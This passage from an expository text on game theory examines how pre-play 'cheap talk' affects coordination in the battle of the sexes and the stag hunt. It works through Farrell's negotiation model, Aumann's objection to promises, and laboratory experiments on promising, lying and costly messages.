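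Deceptive agents earned low payoffs in the two-player game, where a partner could respond by defecting. In a four-player game with a shared resource, players could not exclude a free-rider from the benefits, and a deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 per round without messages and 7.13 with them.

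## The battle of the sexes: agreeing when each prefers a different outcome

Promises of high effort fail in the prisoner's dilemma because nobody has a reason to keep them. In the battle of the sexes, each player would keep a promise that the other believed, but the two want to make different promises. Farrell and Rabin tell the usual story, in which Pat and Chris want to spend the evening together and must choose between the opera and a prize fight. Pat's payoff comes first in each cell.

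| | Chris: opera | Chris: fight |
|---|---|---|
| Pat: opera | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Pat: fight | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Meeting at the opera is one Nash equilibrium and meeting at the fight is another. Pat's "I'm going to the opera" and Chris's "I'm going to the fight" are therefore both self-committing. They are also self-signalling, like Susan's "I'm off to Eatery 2". If only one player can speak, that player names the event they prefer and the other follows. If both speak at once and name different events, the statements "conflict and cancel", as Farrell and Rabin put it, unless both players already know whose statement to follow.

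Without talk, neither player has reason to expect the other to give way, since their positions mirror each other. The game's third equilibrium, in which both players randomise, fits this situation. Suppose Pat goes to the opera with probability $a$. Chris then expects $a$ from the opera and $2(1-a)$ from the fight, and he is willing to randomise only if these are equal, so $a = 2/3$. By the same reasoning, Chris goes to the fight with probability 2/3. They meet with probability $2\cdot\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac13 = \tfrac49$, and each expects a payoff of 2/3. Both would be better off if either of them gave in, since even the less favoured meeting place is worth 1.

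### Farrell's negotiation, round by round

Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied how far announcements can help players in this position. His players are firms thinking of entering a market with room for only one of them, but he notes that the analysis also fits bargaining and the choice of compatibility standards. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, sets out the assumptions:

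- In each round, both players announce at the same moment which action they intend to take.
- The first pair of announcements that forms an equilibrium counts as an agreement, and the players carry it out. They ignore every other pair.
- If the talk ends without an agreement, they play the mixed equilibrium.
- Both players use the same probabilities of insisting and conceding, because nothing in the game gives them different roles.

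Take a single round, and let $x$ be the probability that each player announces their own favourite. If Pat insists on the opera, she gets 2 when Chris concedes and falls back on the mixed equilibrium when he insists too. If she concedes by announcing the fight, she gets 1 when Chris insists. When both concede, Pat has announced the fight and Chris the opera, so they have no agreement then either. Her expected payoffs are

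$$\text{insist: } 2(1-x)+\tfrac23x, \qquad \text{concede: } x+\tfrac23(1-x).$$

These are equal at $x = 4/5$, where both equal 14/15. One round of talk raises each player's expected payoff from 2/3 to 14/15, though the players agree in just 32% of cases and can otherwise coordinate only by chance.

With two rounds, a conflict in the first is less serious because the players have another chance to agree. The calculation is the same, except that a conflict is now worth 14/15 instead of 2/3. Each player insists with probability 16/17 in the first round and has an expected payoff of 254/255.

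The general rule is simple. Let $w$ be what each player expects after a conflict, and let $d = 1-w$ be its shortfall from 1. Equating the payoffs from insisting and conceding gives

$$x=\frac{1+d}{1+2d}, \qquad \text{expected payoff}=1-\frac{d^2}{1+2d}.$$

Adding a round at the start therefore changes a shortfall of $d$ to $d^2/(1+2d)$. Every meeting gives the two players a combined payoff of 3, so the probability of meeting is two thirds of each player's expected payoff.

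| Rounds of talk | Probability of insisting in the first round | Expected payoff of each player | Probability of meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2/3 | 44.4% |
| 1 | 4/5 | 14/15 | 62.2% |
| 2 | 16/17 | 254/255 | 66.4% |
| 3 | 256/257 | 65,534/65,535 | 66.7% |

The shortfall shrinks fast. Its reciprocals are 3, 15, 255 and 65,535, and adding 1 to each gives 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, each the square of the one before. But the expected payoff approaches 1 and never exceeds it, and even with unlimited talk Pat and Chris spend a third of their evenings apart. Letting a fair coin choose the meeting place would give each player 1.5.

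The extra rounds do so little because the players use them to hold out. With three rounds, both players almost always insist in the first, and most agreements come in the last. The payoff cannot exceed 1 because each player must be willing to concede in every round. A player who concedes gets exactly 1 if the other insists. If both concede, they continue without an agreement, which is worth less than 1.

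Farrell concludes that talk of this kind cannot achieve complete coordination if there is even a small conflict of interest. If a player's favourite place is worth 1.1 instead of 2, the limit on each player's expected payoff is still 1, so the players meet at most 95% of the time ($2/2.1$). If both places are worth exactly 1 to both players, each extra round halves the chance that they fail to meet, and with enough rounds they almost certainly meet. Farrell and Rabin compare that case to a "sidewalk shuffle", in which two pedestrians keep stepping the same way but eventually get past each other.

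The result also depends on the less favoured outcome being worth something. Rasmusen (2001), in *Notes on Item 30*, points out that a firm in Farrell's model that stays out must earn more if its rival enters than if neither does. This assumption is unusual, though it makes sense if the firms also compete in a second market and entry raises the entrant's costs there. If a firm that stays out always gets zero, the mixed equilibrium and conceding are both worth zero to each firm. Each firm therefore always announces that it will enter, and the talk achieves nothing.

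### The worst a negotiator can do

In 1994, Rabin proved a related result for games in general. As Farrell and Rabin summarise it, if there are enough rounds of talk, each player's expected payoff in every plausible equilibrium is at least what that player would get in the other's favourite Nash equilibrium. This is because either player can always give in and let the other choose the equilibrium.

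Pat and Chris each get 1 in the other's favourite equilibrium, so Farrell's limit equals Rabin's floor. Long negotiation raises each player's payoff above the mixed equilibrium's 2/3, but only to what either could have had by conceding at the start.

The floor holds only if players take certain statements at their usual meaning, so that "You choose" hands over the choice. Without that condition, babbling followed by the mixed equilibrium is still an equilibrium of the game with talk, and it gives each player only 2/3. According to Crawford's survey, Rabin assumed only that players maximise their expected payoffs given their beliefs, and that conventions about language restrict those beliefs. He did not need to assume that the players reach an equilibrium.

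Farrell and Rabin note that a rigid social convention may serve the players better than talk when it is unclear who controls the conversation. For instance, if Pat and Chris met often, and Pat always chose on even dates and Chris on odd ones, they would never miss each other and would each get an average payoff of 1.5. But in a game of pure coordination, Farrell and Rabin think talk usually does better, because people can fit what they say to the occasion.

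### A fair coin made of words

A public coin toss would settle the matter fairly. If heads means the opera and tails the fight, each player wants to follow the coin as long as the other does. This is a correlated equilibrium, and each player's expected payoff before the toss is 1.5.

Pat and Chris can produce the same odds without a coin by using a jointly controlled lottery. In the procedure Farrell and Rabin describe, each says "odd" or "even" at the same moment. If they say the same word, both go to the opera; otherwise, both go to the fight.

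Suppose Chris chooses each word with probability 1/2. The words then match half the time whether Pat says "odd" or "even". She cannot shift the odds, so she may as well randomise too, and then Chris cannot shift them either. Each expects a payoff of $\tfrac12\cdot2+\tfrac12\cdot1=1.5$. Once both have spoken, they know where to meet. The draw needs no enforcement because both possible results are Nash equilibria, so neither player gains by going elsewhere.

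The players can obtain other odds in a similar way. To give the opera a probability of 1/3, for example, each names 0, 1 or 2, and they go to the opera if the sum is divisible by 3. As long as one of them picks each number with equal probability, the other's choice does not affect the odds.

The procedure works only if the players speak simultaneously. If Chris heard Pat say "odd" before he answered, he would say "even" and get his favourite evening every time. The standard model prevents this with synchronous rounds, in which each player has to send a message before receiving the other's. An outsider who could delay or alter even one message could control the outcome in the same way, so the lottery also relies on message integrity.

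Farrell and Rabin doubt that people will behave this way. They find it more plausible that each player will argue for their own favourite and that any agreement will come from that argument. A designer who could set the rules of the conversation would choose the lottery, but Farrell and Rabin think of cheap talk as people using ordinary language, in which "odd" does not refer to the opera.

This is a judgement about behaviour, and it is less persuasive when people can talk freely. Friends do toss coins, and either player could propose the odd-or-even procedure in plain English. Both would prefer its expected payoff of 1.5 to a long dispute worth 1. But Pat might still refuse in the hope of getting 2, and they would then argue about whether to hold a lottery.

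### Who speaks, and how often

In *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) tested four versions of the game in the laboratory. Messages could state only which action the sender planned to take. Crawford's survey reports how often the subjects coordinated on one of the two equilibria:

| Communication before play | Coordination |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
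| One player announces | 95% |
| Both announce, one round | 55% |
| Both announce, three rounds | 63% |

With one-way talk, the pairs almost always ended up at the sender's favourite equilibrium, which is efficient but unequal. If the sender is chosen at random, each player is equally likely to get their way, just as if they had tossed a fair coin to choose the equilibrium. Two-way talk works less well because the players can make conflicting announcements.

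Crawford considers the results very close to predictions based on Farrell's analysis. One round of two-way talk helped and three rounds helped a little more, but more than a third of the pairs still failed to coordinate. The percentages above for Pat and Chris do not apply to this experiment because they depend on payoffs of 2 and 1. Deloche (2004) reports in *Game theory and history of economic thought* that subjects who could not talk coordinated more often than the mixed equilibrium predicts, so Farrell's starting point is only roughly right.

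Farrell and Rabin caution that many subjects made announcements that were neither self-signalling nor self-committing, apparently hoping for an attractive payoff outside equilibrium. Such announcements would make two-way talk look worse in this evidence than it is. This account is hard to reconcile with a plain battle of the sexes, where each action belongs to an equilibrium, so either announcement is self-committing.

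Because subjects could only name an action, the experiment also could not show whether people would propose a fair procedure if they were free to. Crawford's survey describes two kinds of relevant evidence. In Alvin Roth's bargaining experiments, where subjects could say more or less what they liked, talk tended to focus them on one or two norms of fairness. In an experiment by Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio, subjects could not talk but received a public, non-binding suggestion about which equilibrium to play. When the suggestion was one of three equally good and symmetric equilibria, they coordinated 98% of the time, compared with 40% without a suggestion. When it was an "unfair" equilibrium, the rate was only 16%. People evidently care about fairness when they choose an equilibrium, so a fair lottery is more likely to succeed than Farrell and Rabin allow. But in the second experiment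 an outsider supplied the suggestion, so the subjects did not have to agree on one themselves.

Deloche examines letters between the economists Léon Walras and Antoine-Augustin Cournot. Walras wanted Cournot to write an article promoting the use of mathematics in economics. Cournot replied that Walras should write it, and Walras did. Deloche treats this as a battle of the sexes in which each man preferred to leave the article to the other, and infers that taking turns to speak works better than speaking simultaneously. A single exchange of letters cannot support that conclusion, especially since Deloche had to assume the payoffs.

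### Players who think only a few steps ahead

Farrell's players calculate exactly how often to insist, and each expects the other to do the same. People facing an unfamiliar game may do something simpler. Ellingsen and Östling, in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, accept that a symmetric equilibrium makes some sense in the battle of the sexes but think it generally describes inexperienced players who cannot talk poorly. They use a level-$k$ model instead, in which a level-0 player acts at random, a level-1 player best-responds to a level-0 player, a level-2 player best-responds to a level-1 player, and so on. They also assume that players tell the truth whenever lying would gain them nothing.

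With one-way talk, this model predicts that the pair will meet at the sender's favourite, as 95% of Cooper and colleagues' pairs did. Pat announces the opera and goes there whether she is a level-1 sender, who thinks Chris will choose at random, or a level-2 sender, who expects Chris to believe her. A level-1 Chris believes her and follows.

When both announce, the outcome depends on who meets whom. A level-1 player believes the other's announcement and goes to the place it names. A level-2 player expects to be followed, so she announces her favourite and goes there whatever she hears. Three cases show what can happen:

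- If Pat is level 2 and Chris is level 1, they meet at the opera, even if Chris announced the fight.
- If both are level 2, both insist and they miss each other.
- If both are level 1 and they announce different places, each goes where the other said, and they miss each other too.

In the first case, the players meet after conflicting announcements, whereas under Farrell's rules they would meet only by luck. The players may also misunderstand an apparent agreement. If Pat and Chris both announce the opera, Chris may go because he thinks Pat has already made up her mind, while Pat goes because she thinks Chris will do as she says.

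Crawford (2017), in *Let's talk it over*, applied level-$k$ thinking to Farrell's model of the battle of the sexes. His analysis partly supports Farrell and Rabin's assumptions about how players use language, but it suggests that the players' "agreements" are not a full meeting of minds, and it leads to very different conclusions about how effective talk is. Farrell's ceiling therefore applies only to players who hold accurate beliefs about each other and have no way to tell their roles apart. A level-$k$ population can do better or worse, depending on its mix of levels, which has to be estimated from data.

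### When the strength of a preference is private

Pat and Chris each know exactly how much the other dislikes giving way. Colleagues choosing common software may know which program each person prefers but not how much the others would mind switching. Talk could then also identify who minds less.

Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025) studied this problem experimentally in *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*. Two players choose between $X$ and $Y$ and get nothing if they choose differently. Both know that player 1 prefers to meet at $X$ and player 2 at $Y$. Meeting at their favourite place is worth 1 point to a player. Meeting at the other place is worth 0.65 with 60% probability and 0.90 otherwise, and only that player knows which. Giving way therefore loses a player 0.35 points if the value is 0.65, but only 0.10 if it is 0.90.

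The 144 students at the University of York played 20 rounds each with changing partners, and each point was worth £1. In one treatment both players reported their value, truthfully or not, before choosing. In another only one of them did, and in the third neither did.

When both players report, there is an equilibrium in which both are fully honest. If their reports differ, they meet at the favourite of the player who minds more. If their reports are the same, they play the mixed equilibrium for those values and fail to meet about half the time. This risk discourages a player whose value is 0.90 from claiming 0.65, because if her partner also reports 0.65, they may end up with nothing.

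When only one player reports, honesty is not an equilibrium. If the listener acts on the report, a sender with 0.90 can claim 0.65 and raise her payoff from 0.90 to 1. A selfish sender would always do this, so the report would carry no information.

| Treatment | Honest reports | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | – | 52% |
| Both report | 78% | 63% |
| One reports | 81% | 69% |

Senders were about as honest when lying could pay as when it could not. Even among one-way senders with 0.90, who could gain 10 pence from a successful lie, 79% reported truthfully. Cabrales and colleagues suggest that people may dislike lying itself. The two-way results match the honest equilibrium reasonably well, but they are weak evidence that incentives kept people honest. At the values in the experiment, a player with 0.90 expects 0.729 points from honesty in that equilibrium and 0.727 from lying,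 a difference of about a fifth of a penny.

One-way talk did better because a single report always identifies one meeting place. If the sender cares a lot about the place, the pair go to the sender's favourite, and otherwise to the listener's. With two-way talk, both honest reports can be the same, so the pair can't use them to choose a place. When both players reported honestly, pairs with the same value coordinated in 87 of 168 cases (52%), and pairs with different values reached the efficient outcome in 96 of 125 (77%). Payoffs were higher with one-way than with two-way talk, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level over the whole session, and at the 5% level in the second half.

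### Agreements that survive more talk

The honest equilibrium with two reports may not hold if the players can keep talking. Suppose both have truthfully reported 0.65. The mixed equilibrium then gives each of them 0.39, while a fair lottery between $X$ and $Y$ would give each 0.825, so both would want to abandon the plan and hold the lottery. Game theorists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if the players never reach a point where another agreement would suit both of them better, so the honest equilibrium is not renegotiation-proof.

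The risk of missing each other gives the players a reason to be honest, and they lose that reason if they expect to renegotiate. Suppose both know that identical reports will lead to a fair lottery. A player with 0.90 who tells the truth gets 0.90 if the partner reports 0.65 and 0.95 on average if the partner reports 0.90, or 0.92 overall. If she claims 0.65, she gets 0.95 on average in the first case and 1 in the second, or 0.97 overall.

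Talk can still convey some information when players can renegotiate. Suppose now that Pat and Chris don't know which place the other prefers. Each has a private number $u$ between 0 and 1, and gets $u$ from meeting at the fight and $1-u$ from meeting at the opera. They simultaneously say which place they prefer. If they name the same place, they go there. Otherwise they use the odd-or-even lottery to choose.

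Take a player with $u > 1/2$, who prefers the fight, and let $q$ be the probability that the other player names the fight. The expected payoffs are

$$\text{truth: } qu+(1-q)\tfrac12, \qquad \text{lie: } q\tfrac12+(1-q)(1-u).$$

Honesty is better by exactly $u-\tfrac12$, whatever $q$ is, so the players don't need to know how common each preference is. Further talk cannot undo the agreement either. If both prefer the same place, they are already going there, and if they don't, any change in the odds of the lottery would help one and hurt the other.

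This arrangement reveals which place each player prefers but not how strongly. A player who prefers the fight, whether strongly or slightly, would make whichever statement made the fight most likely. The player risks nothing by exaggerating as long as the two always end up meeting.

In the York experiment the players already knew which place each of them preferred, so under an agreement of this kind they would have needed messages only to run the lottery. They would still have earned 0.875 points each on average, compared with 0.67 in the honest two-way equilibrium and 0.905 if one-way senders were always honest and both players acted on the report. They could have run the lottery with the messages available to them, by each picking "0.65" or "0.90" at random and then meeting at $X$ if the two reports matched and at $Y$ if they did not. This would have required them to ignore what the numbers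 meant, which is the kind of behaviour Farrell and Rabin thought unlikely.

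## The stag hunt: whether a promise to cooperate carries information

In a stag hunt, unlike Pat and Chris's game, both players want the same equilibrium, but aiming for it is risky, and each has to decide whether the other's promise makes it safe enough. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that the promise should make no difference. Farrell and Rabin retell his example with two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, who catch a stag only if both go after it. Either can catch rabbits alone, and does slightly better if the other hunts stag. Artemis's payoff comes first in each cell.

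| | Calliope: stag | Calliope: rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis: stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis: rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

### The better equilibrium and the safer one

The game has a Nash equilibrium in which both players hunt stag and another in which both hunt rabbits. The stag equilibrium Pareto-dominates the rabbit equilibrium, meaning that it gives every player more (9 each instead of 7).

But a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Let $p$ be the probability that Artemis gives to Calliope's hunting stag. Her expected payoffs are

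$$\text{stag: } 9p, \qquad \text{rabbits: } 8p+7(1-p)=7+p.$$

Stag is at least as good as rabbits only if $9p \ge 7+p$, that is, if $p \ge 7/8$. If Artemis doesn't know what Calliope will do and puts the chance that she hunts stag at one half, Artemis expects 4.5 from stag and 7.5 from rabbits. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better against a partner who is equally likely to take either, which here is the rabbit equilibrium. The losses from deviating alone give the same answer, since a player loses 1 by leaving the stag equilibrium and 7 by leaving the rabbit equilibrium.

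In their 1988 theory of equilibrium selection, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used both Pareto dominance and risk dominance, giving Pareto dominance priority when the two conflict. By 1995 Harsanyi had changed his mind and, according to Charness, wrote that Aumann's argument had convinced him to use risk dominance alone.

### Aumann's objection

Suppose Artemis says, "I'll hunt stag." If she thinks Calliope believes her, she expects company and does best to hunt stag, which pays 9 instead of 8. The promise is therefore self-committing. Aumann's objection is that it is not self-signalling:

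- If Artemis intends to hunt stag, she gets 9 when Calliope does the same and 0 when Calliope does not.
- If Artemis intends to hunt rabbits, she gets 8 when Calliope hunts stag and 7 when Calliope does not.

Artemis wants Calliope to hunt stag whether she plans to hunt stag or rabbits herself, so she would make the promise either way if it had any chance of working. Calliope can work this out, so she learns nothing from the promise and hunts rabbits unless she was already at least 7/8 sure that Artemis would hunt stag. A promise from Calliope in return tells Artemis nothing, for the same reason. Aumann concludes that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

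Artemis's promise thus passes one of the two tests of credibility. Susan's "I'm off to Eatery 2" passed both, and her promise of high effort passed neither.

A few honest people would not rescue the promise. Suppose Calliope starts out thinking that Artemis is equally likely to intend either action, and that a share $h$ of those who intend to hunt rabbits would refuse to lie. After hearing the promise, she should believe in the stag with probability

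$$\frac{\tfrac12}{\tfrac12+\tfrac12(1-h)}=\frac{1}{2-h}.$$

This reaches 7/8 only when $h$ is at least 6/7. Artemis gains at most 1 by lying, so a mild distaste for lying would keep her honest, but nearly everyone would need to have it.

### Whether the decision or the message comes first

Aumann assumes that Artemis may already intend to hunt rabbits when she speaks. Farrell had discussed this criticism in 1988, and found it "compelling" if a player decides on her move before her message, but thought that "matters are rather unclear" if she speaks first. If Artemis has not yet decided and expects Calliope to believe her promise to hunt stag, she will want to keep it. She would promise stag and hunt rabbits only if she doubted that the promise would persuade Calliope. Farrell and Rabin later acknowledged the force of Aumann's argument but suspected that talk would "do a good deal" to get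 both hunters to hunt stag.

When only Artemis speaks, it makes no formal difference whether she chooses her message or her action first. She learns nothing between the two choices, so she has the same four combinations of message and action either way, and Calliope sees only the message. Charness considers both views internally consistent. The cheap-talk extension has one equilibrium in which Calliope trusts promises and Artemis promises stag and hunts it, and another in which Calliope ignores promises and both hunt rabbits whatever Artemis says.

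Stronger assumptions about language are not enough to guarantee cooperation either. Ellingsen and Östling cite a 2007 result by Pei-yu Lo for players who share a language and know that they do. No player has a reason to announce rabbits, but both actions remain possible after an announcement of stag. Jamison's *Valuable Cheap Talk and Equilibrium Selection* (2020) does reach the efficient equilibrium in a model with unlimited talk, but only by also requiring that the players talk optimally.

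Farrell's reply is weakest when some players' intentions really are fixed. In the model in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), some players always take the hostile action, and ordinary players want to cooperate only if they are confident enough that the other side will. Cheap-talk messages then convey no information in any stationary equilibrium, even if the two sides alternate messages for many rounds.

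### Experiments with and without a motive to mislead

*Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) reports an experiment on a stag hunt to which Aumann's argument does not apply. Players who both hunted stag got 1,000 points each, and a player who hunted stag alone got nothing. A player who hunted rabbit got 800 whatever the partner did, and so had nothing to gain by falsely promising to hunt stag. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, both players hunted stag in 0% of pairings without messages, 53% when one player could announce an action and 90% when both could.

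Unlike Pat and Chris, the players in a stag hunt want to make the same announcement, and if both promise to cooperate, the promises can reassure them both. If only one player sends a message, she still has to guess whether the other trusts her.

*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) compares this game with one where Aumann's argument applies. The subjects, at the University of Manchester, sat at computers in two rooms and played ten rounds, each time with a new partner from the other room. The actions had neutral names, Red for stag and Blue for rabbits. In the sessions with messages, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose …" simultaneously. A third game reversed the motive, so that a rabbit hunter wanted the partner to hunt rabbits too. In all three games, a player who chose stag earned 1,000 if the partner also chose it and 0 otherwise.

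| Game | Rabbits pay, if the partner hunts rabbits | Rabbits pay, if the partner hunts stag | Probability needed for stag | Announcements of stag | Agreements on stag that both kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 800 | 800 | 4/5 | 86% | 137 of 148 (93%) |
| II | 700 | 900 | 7/8 | 81% | 32 of 130 (25%) |
| III | 900 | 700 | 3/4 | 52% | 18 of 25 (72%) |

Without messages, subjects in all three games drifted towards hunting rabbits. Messages raised the share of pairs in which both partners hunted stag from 2% to 70% in game I, but only from 5.5% to 18.5% in game II. Subjects made about as many promises in game II as in game I, but broke most of their agreements in game II. Messages also raised the share of game II pairs in which one partner hunted stag and the other rabbits, from 27% to 47%.

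Promises in game II carried some information. Players who had announced stag hunted stag 45% of the time, compared with 28% for players who had announced rabbits. But even when both players had promised stag, each kept the promise only about half the time, far short of the 7/8 needed for stag to do as well as rabbits. At that rate, hunting stag earned 496 points on average and hunting rabbits earned 799. The best plan was to promise stag and hunt rabbits, as Aumann's argument suggests.

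In game III a promise of stag is self-signalling, and both players usually kept an agreement to hunt stag. But about half of the announcements were for rabbits. Many subjects apparently used the messages to secure 900 points instead of risking them for another 100. Clark and colleagues calculate that, given how people responded to announcements, announcing stag would have been the better choice only if the rabbit equilibrium had been worth less than about 850.

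### Written promises in Barcelona

Charness found much more trust. In three stag hunts to which Aumann's objection applies, he used the one-way paper slips that had failed in his prisoner's dilemma. Two players who both hunted stag got 90 pesetas each, and two who both hunted rabbit got 70 each. If only one hunted stag, the rabbit hunter got 80 and the stag hunter got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the game. To make hunting stag worthwhile, a player therefore had to be at least 2/3, 6/7 or 7/8 sure that the partner would do the same. (Charness gives 5/6 for the second game, but his payoffs imply 6/7.) The payoffs in the last game are ten times those in Aumann's example.

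In another treatment, based on the second game, senders had to record their action before filling in the slip, and receivers knew this. Charness also ran sessions that used his one-way slips with the payoffs from Clark and colleagues' game II and from Cooper and colleagues' game.

| Treatment | Senders who promised stag | Promises the sender kept | Pairs who both hunted stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | – | – | 16% |
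| Message, then action | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Action, then message | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| Message, then action: payoffs of Manchester game II | 100% | 89% | 84% |
| Message, then action: Cooper and colleagues' payoffs | 83% | 97% | 72% |

When senders spoke first, both players hunted stag in 84%, 88% and 86% of cases in the three games, so the degree of risk hardly mattered. Without messages, the share of stag choices fell from 55–60% in the first two rounds to 35–40% in the last two.

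When senders chose their action before sending a message, they chose stag in 85 of 180 pairings and announced it in all but one of these. Of the 95 who chose rabbits, 63 also announced stag, as Aumann expected. A promise to hunt stag therefore raised the probability that the sender was doing so only from 47% to 57%, and the receiver needed at least 86% for stag to be the better choice.

This supports Farrell's distinction as a point about psychology, since the order makes no formal difference. Charness suggests that senders and receivers notice the self-interest behind a promise more easily when the action is already on paper. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of order, because the wording on the slips also differed. Senders who spoke first wrote "I intend to play", and those who acted first wrote "I indicate that my play is". The second statement is a lie if the sender knows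 it is false, while people can change their minds about an intention, so one might have expected the second wording to make senders more honest.

The percentages from the action-first treatment are also less certain than they look, because they come from only 36 subjects, in six groups that did not mix. Two groups hunted stag almost throughout, two quickly switched to hunting rabbits, and two were still divided after ten rounds. When each group is counted as one observation, the result differs significantly from the treatment in which senders spoke first, but not from the treatment without messages.

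### Why Manchester and Barcelona disagree

The payoffs cannot explain the gap between the two studies, because Charness reached 84% with the same payoffs Clark and colleagues had used when they got 18.5%. Charness thinks any of three other differences could have contributed: in Manchester, both players sent messages, they used computers instead of paper, and they came from a different student population.

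The number of speakers probably accounts for some of the gap. Anthony Burton, Graham Loomes and Martin Sefton compared one-way and two-way talk directly in *Communication and Efficiency in Coordination Game Experiments* (2005). According to Ellingsen and Östling, both players hunted stag in 52% of pairings with one-way talk and 34% with two-way talk. That difference is in the right direction but much too small to explain the whole gap. The paper slips don't obviously explain the rest, since people in Barcelona readily broke written promises in the prisoner's dilemma, although writing a promise down might make people more reluctant to break it when they have little to gain by lying.

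A more convincing explanation is that trust and distrust both sustain themselves. In Manchester's game II, people broke so many agreements that it was best to ignore them. In Barcelona's version of Aumann's game, senders kept 79 of 89 promises (89%), just above the 87.5% threshold for trusting them to be the better choice. With slightly more liars, receivers would have done better to respond to a promise by hunting rabbits. Two populations with similar habits could therefore end up behaving very differently.

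Groups split this way in the 2005 experiment. Most players promised stag and hunted it if their partner had promised it too, but a significant minority misrepresented their intentions. In some of the sessions with such players, everyone converged on promising stag and hunting rabbits. If a group's behaviour can shift like this, neither 18.5% nor 86% measures how credible a promise is in general.

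The contrast between Manchester's games I and II is better evidence for Aumann, because Clark and colleagues used the same procedure for both and obtained similar results when they repeated all the sessions two years later. Game II differed from game I not only in the motive to mislead but also in requiring more confidence that the partner would cooperate, 7/8 instead of 4/5. But subjects behaved almost identically in the two games without messages, and in Barcelona a larger change in the threshold had no visible effect. The motive to mislead is therefore probably the main reason messages helped less in game II.

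Agranov (2024), in *Communication in stag hunt games*, varied how evenly the payoffs favoured the two players. Talk improved efficiency when both players benefited from the Pareto-dominant equilibrium. Otherwise it had little effect, whether one player or both announced an action.

### How a promise can work on people who think only a few steps ahead

Ellingsen and Östling apply their level-$k$ model to Aumann's payoffs. Without talk, a level-1 hunter expects a partner who chooses at random, and so chooses rabbits. A level-2 hunter expects a level-1 partner and chooses rabbits too, as does everyone at higher levels.

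With one-way talk, the players reason as follows:

- A level-1 sender thinks that the listener will act at random whatever she hears. She hunts rabbits and, since she sees nothing to gain from lying, says so.
- A level-1 listener assumes that the sender is telling the truth and hunts whatever the sender named.
- A level-2 sender expects a listener of this kind, so she promises stag and hunts it.
- A level-2 listener expects to hear "rabbits". If she hears "stag" instead, she assumes that the sender is a truthful level-0 player, and hunts stag.

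Players at higher levels act like level-2 players. Aumann's liar never appears, because senders who hunt rabbits expect a promise to have no effect, and senders who expect a promise to work prefer to keep it. The promise works even though it is not self-signalling.

If both can speak, a level-1 player plans to follow her partner's announcement. She cannot yet predict her own action, so she announces one at random. Players at level 2 and above promise stag and hunt it whatever they hear. Only two level-1 players can fail to reach the stag, and they get 6 each on average. If a share $s$ of players are at level 1 and the rest are higher, the average payoffs are

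$$\text{one-way talk: } 9-2s, \qquad \text{two-way talk: } 9-3s^2.$$

Two-way talk is better when $s$ is less than 2/3, which fits the results of Cooper and colleagues. The model also fits the honesty of Charness's senders.

Ellingsen and Östling's model does not fit the Manchester results. It gives the same predictions for games I and II and implies that no one would break a mutual promise to hunt stag, but half the players in game II did. The model is intended for people who are new to a game, and most experiments let subjects learn over many rounds, so these results are not a strict test. However, the Manchester players seem to have learned to deceive, and a model without deception cannot describe that.

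### Nine players and the weakest link

A single doubtful member matters more in a larger group. Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, studied groups of nine in which each person chose an effort from 1 to 7. In their minimum game, the lowest effort in the group determined the common benefit. A player's earnings in dollars were

$$0.6+0.2\times\text{(lowest effort)}-0.1\times\text{(own effort)}.$$

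Each of the nine players earned $1.30 if all chose effort level 7 and $0.70 if all chose 1. A player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned $0.10. Everyone choosing the same level is an equilibrium, whichever level it is. If each of the other eight will choose either 7 or 1, a player who chooses 7 can expect to earn at least as much as by choosing 1 only if there is at least an even chance that all eight choose 7. If they choose independently, each must choose 7 with a probability of at least about 92%.

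Aumann's objection applies here too, because no player is ever worse off when the others work harder. In the sessions with messages, before each of eight rounds, all nine players sent a number from 1 to 7 at the same time and then saw how many people had sent each number.

About 80% of subjects chose 7 in the first round whether or not they could send messages. Among those who announced 7 in that round, 86% also chose it. Talk helped mainly by sustaining the initial optimism. Without messages, cooperation collapsed, and by the last round none of the four groups had a majority at 7, compared with six of the eight groups that could send messages.

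The process failed in the other two groups with messages. One fell to the worst equilibrium and the other settled around 4 and 5. Many of their members announced 7 and then chose less, and some announced 1. Members of one of these groups earned an average of $3.90 over the session, less than the average in any group without messages and far below the possible $10.40.

Blume and Ortmann also ran a median game, in which payoffs depended on the middle effort of the nine players, so one person's low choice could not spoil the result. A player planning an effort of 4 would not want the median to rise to 7, so she has less reason to exaggerate. With messages, a majority chose 7 in seven of eight groups, compared with two of eight without them, and efficient choices were already more common in the first round.

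### Promises with a price

A small charge for speaking can make Artemis's promise to hunt stag self-signalling. Suppose a promise costs $c$ and Calliope will hunt rabbits unless she believes one. If she believes Artemis, Artemis gets $9-c$ by keeping the promise and $8-c$ by breaking it, compared with 7 for saying nothing. When $c$ is between 1 and 2, Artemis gains from promising only if she keeps her word, but a promise that carries a charge is no longer cheap talk.

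In *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages*, Blume, Kriss and Weber (2016) tested the effect of charging for messages. They used the game from Cooper and colleagues' experiment, in which hunting stag together pays 1,000 and hunting rabbits pays 800. Their 250 subjects played 40 rounds with changing partners. In each round, both players could send a message or stay silent.

| Cost of a message, in points | Players who promised stag | Players who hunted stag |
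|---|---|---|
| Messages unavailable | – | 42% |
| 0 | 89% | 87% |
| 10 | 24% | 83% |
| 100 | 11% | 76% |
| 300 | 5% | 28% |

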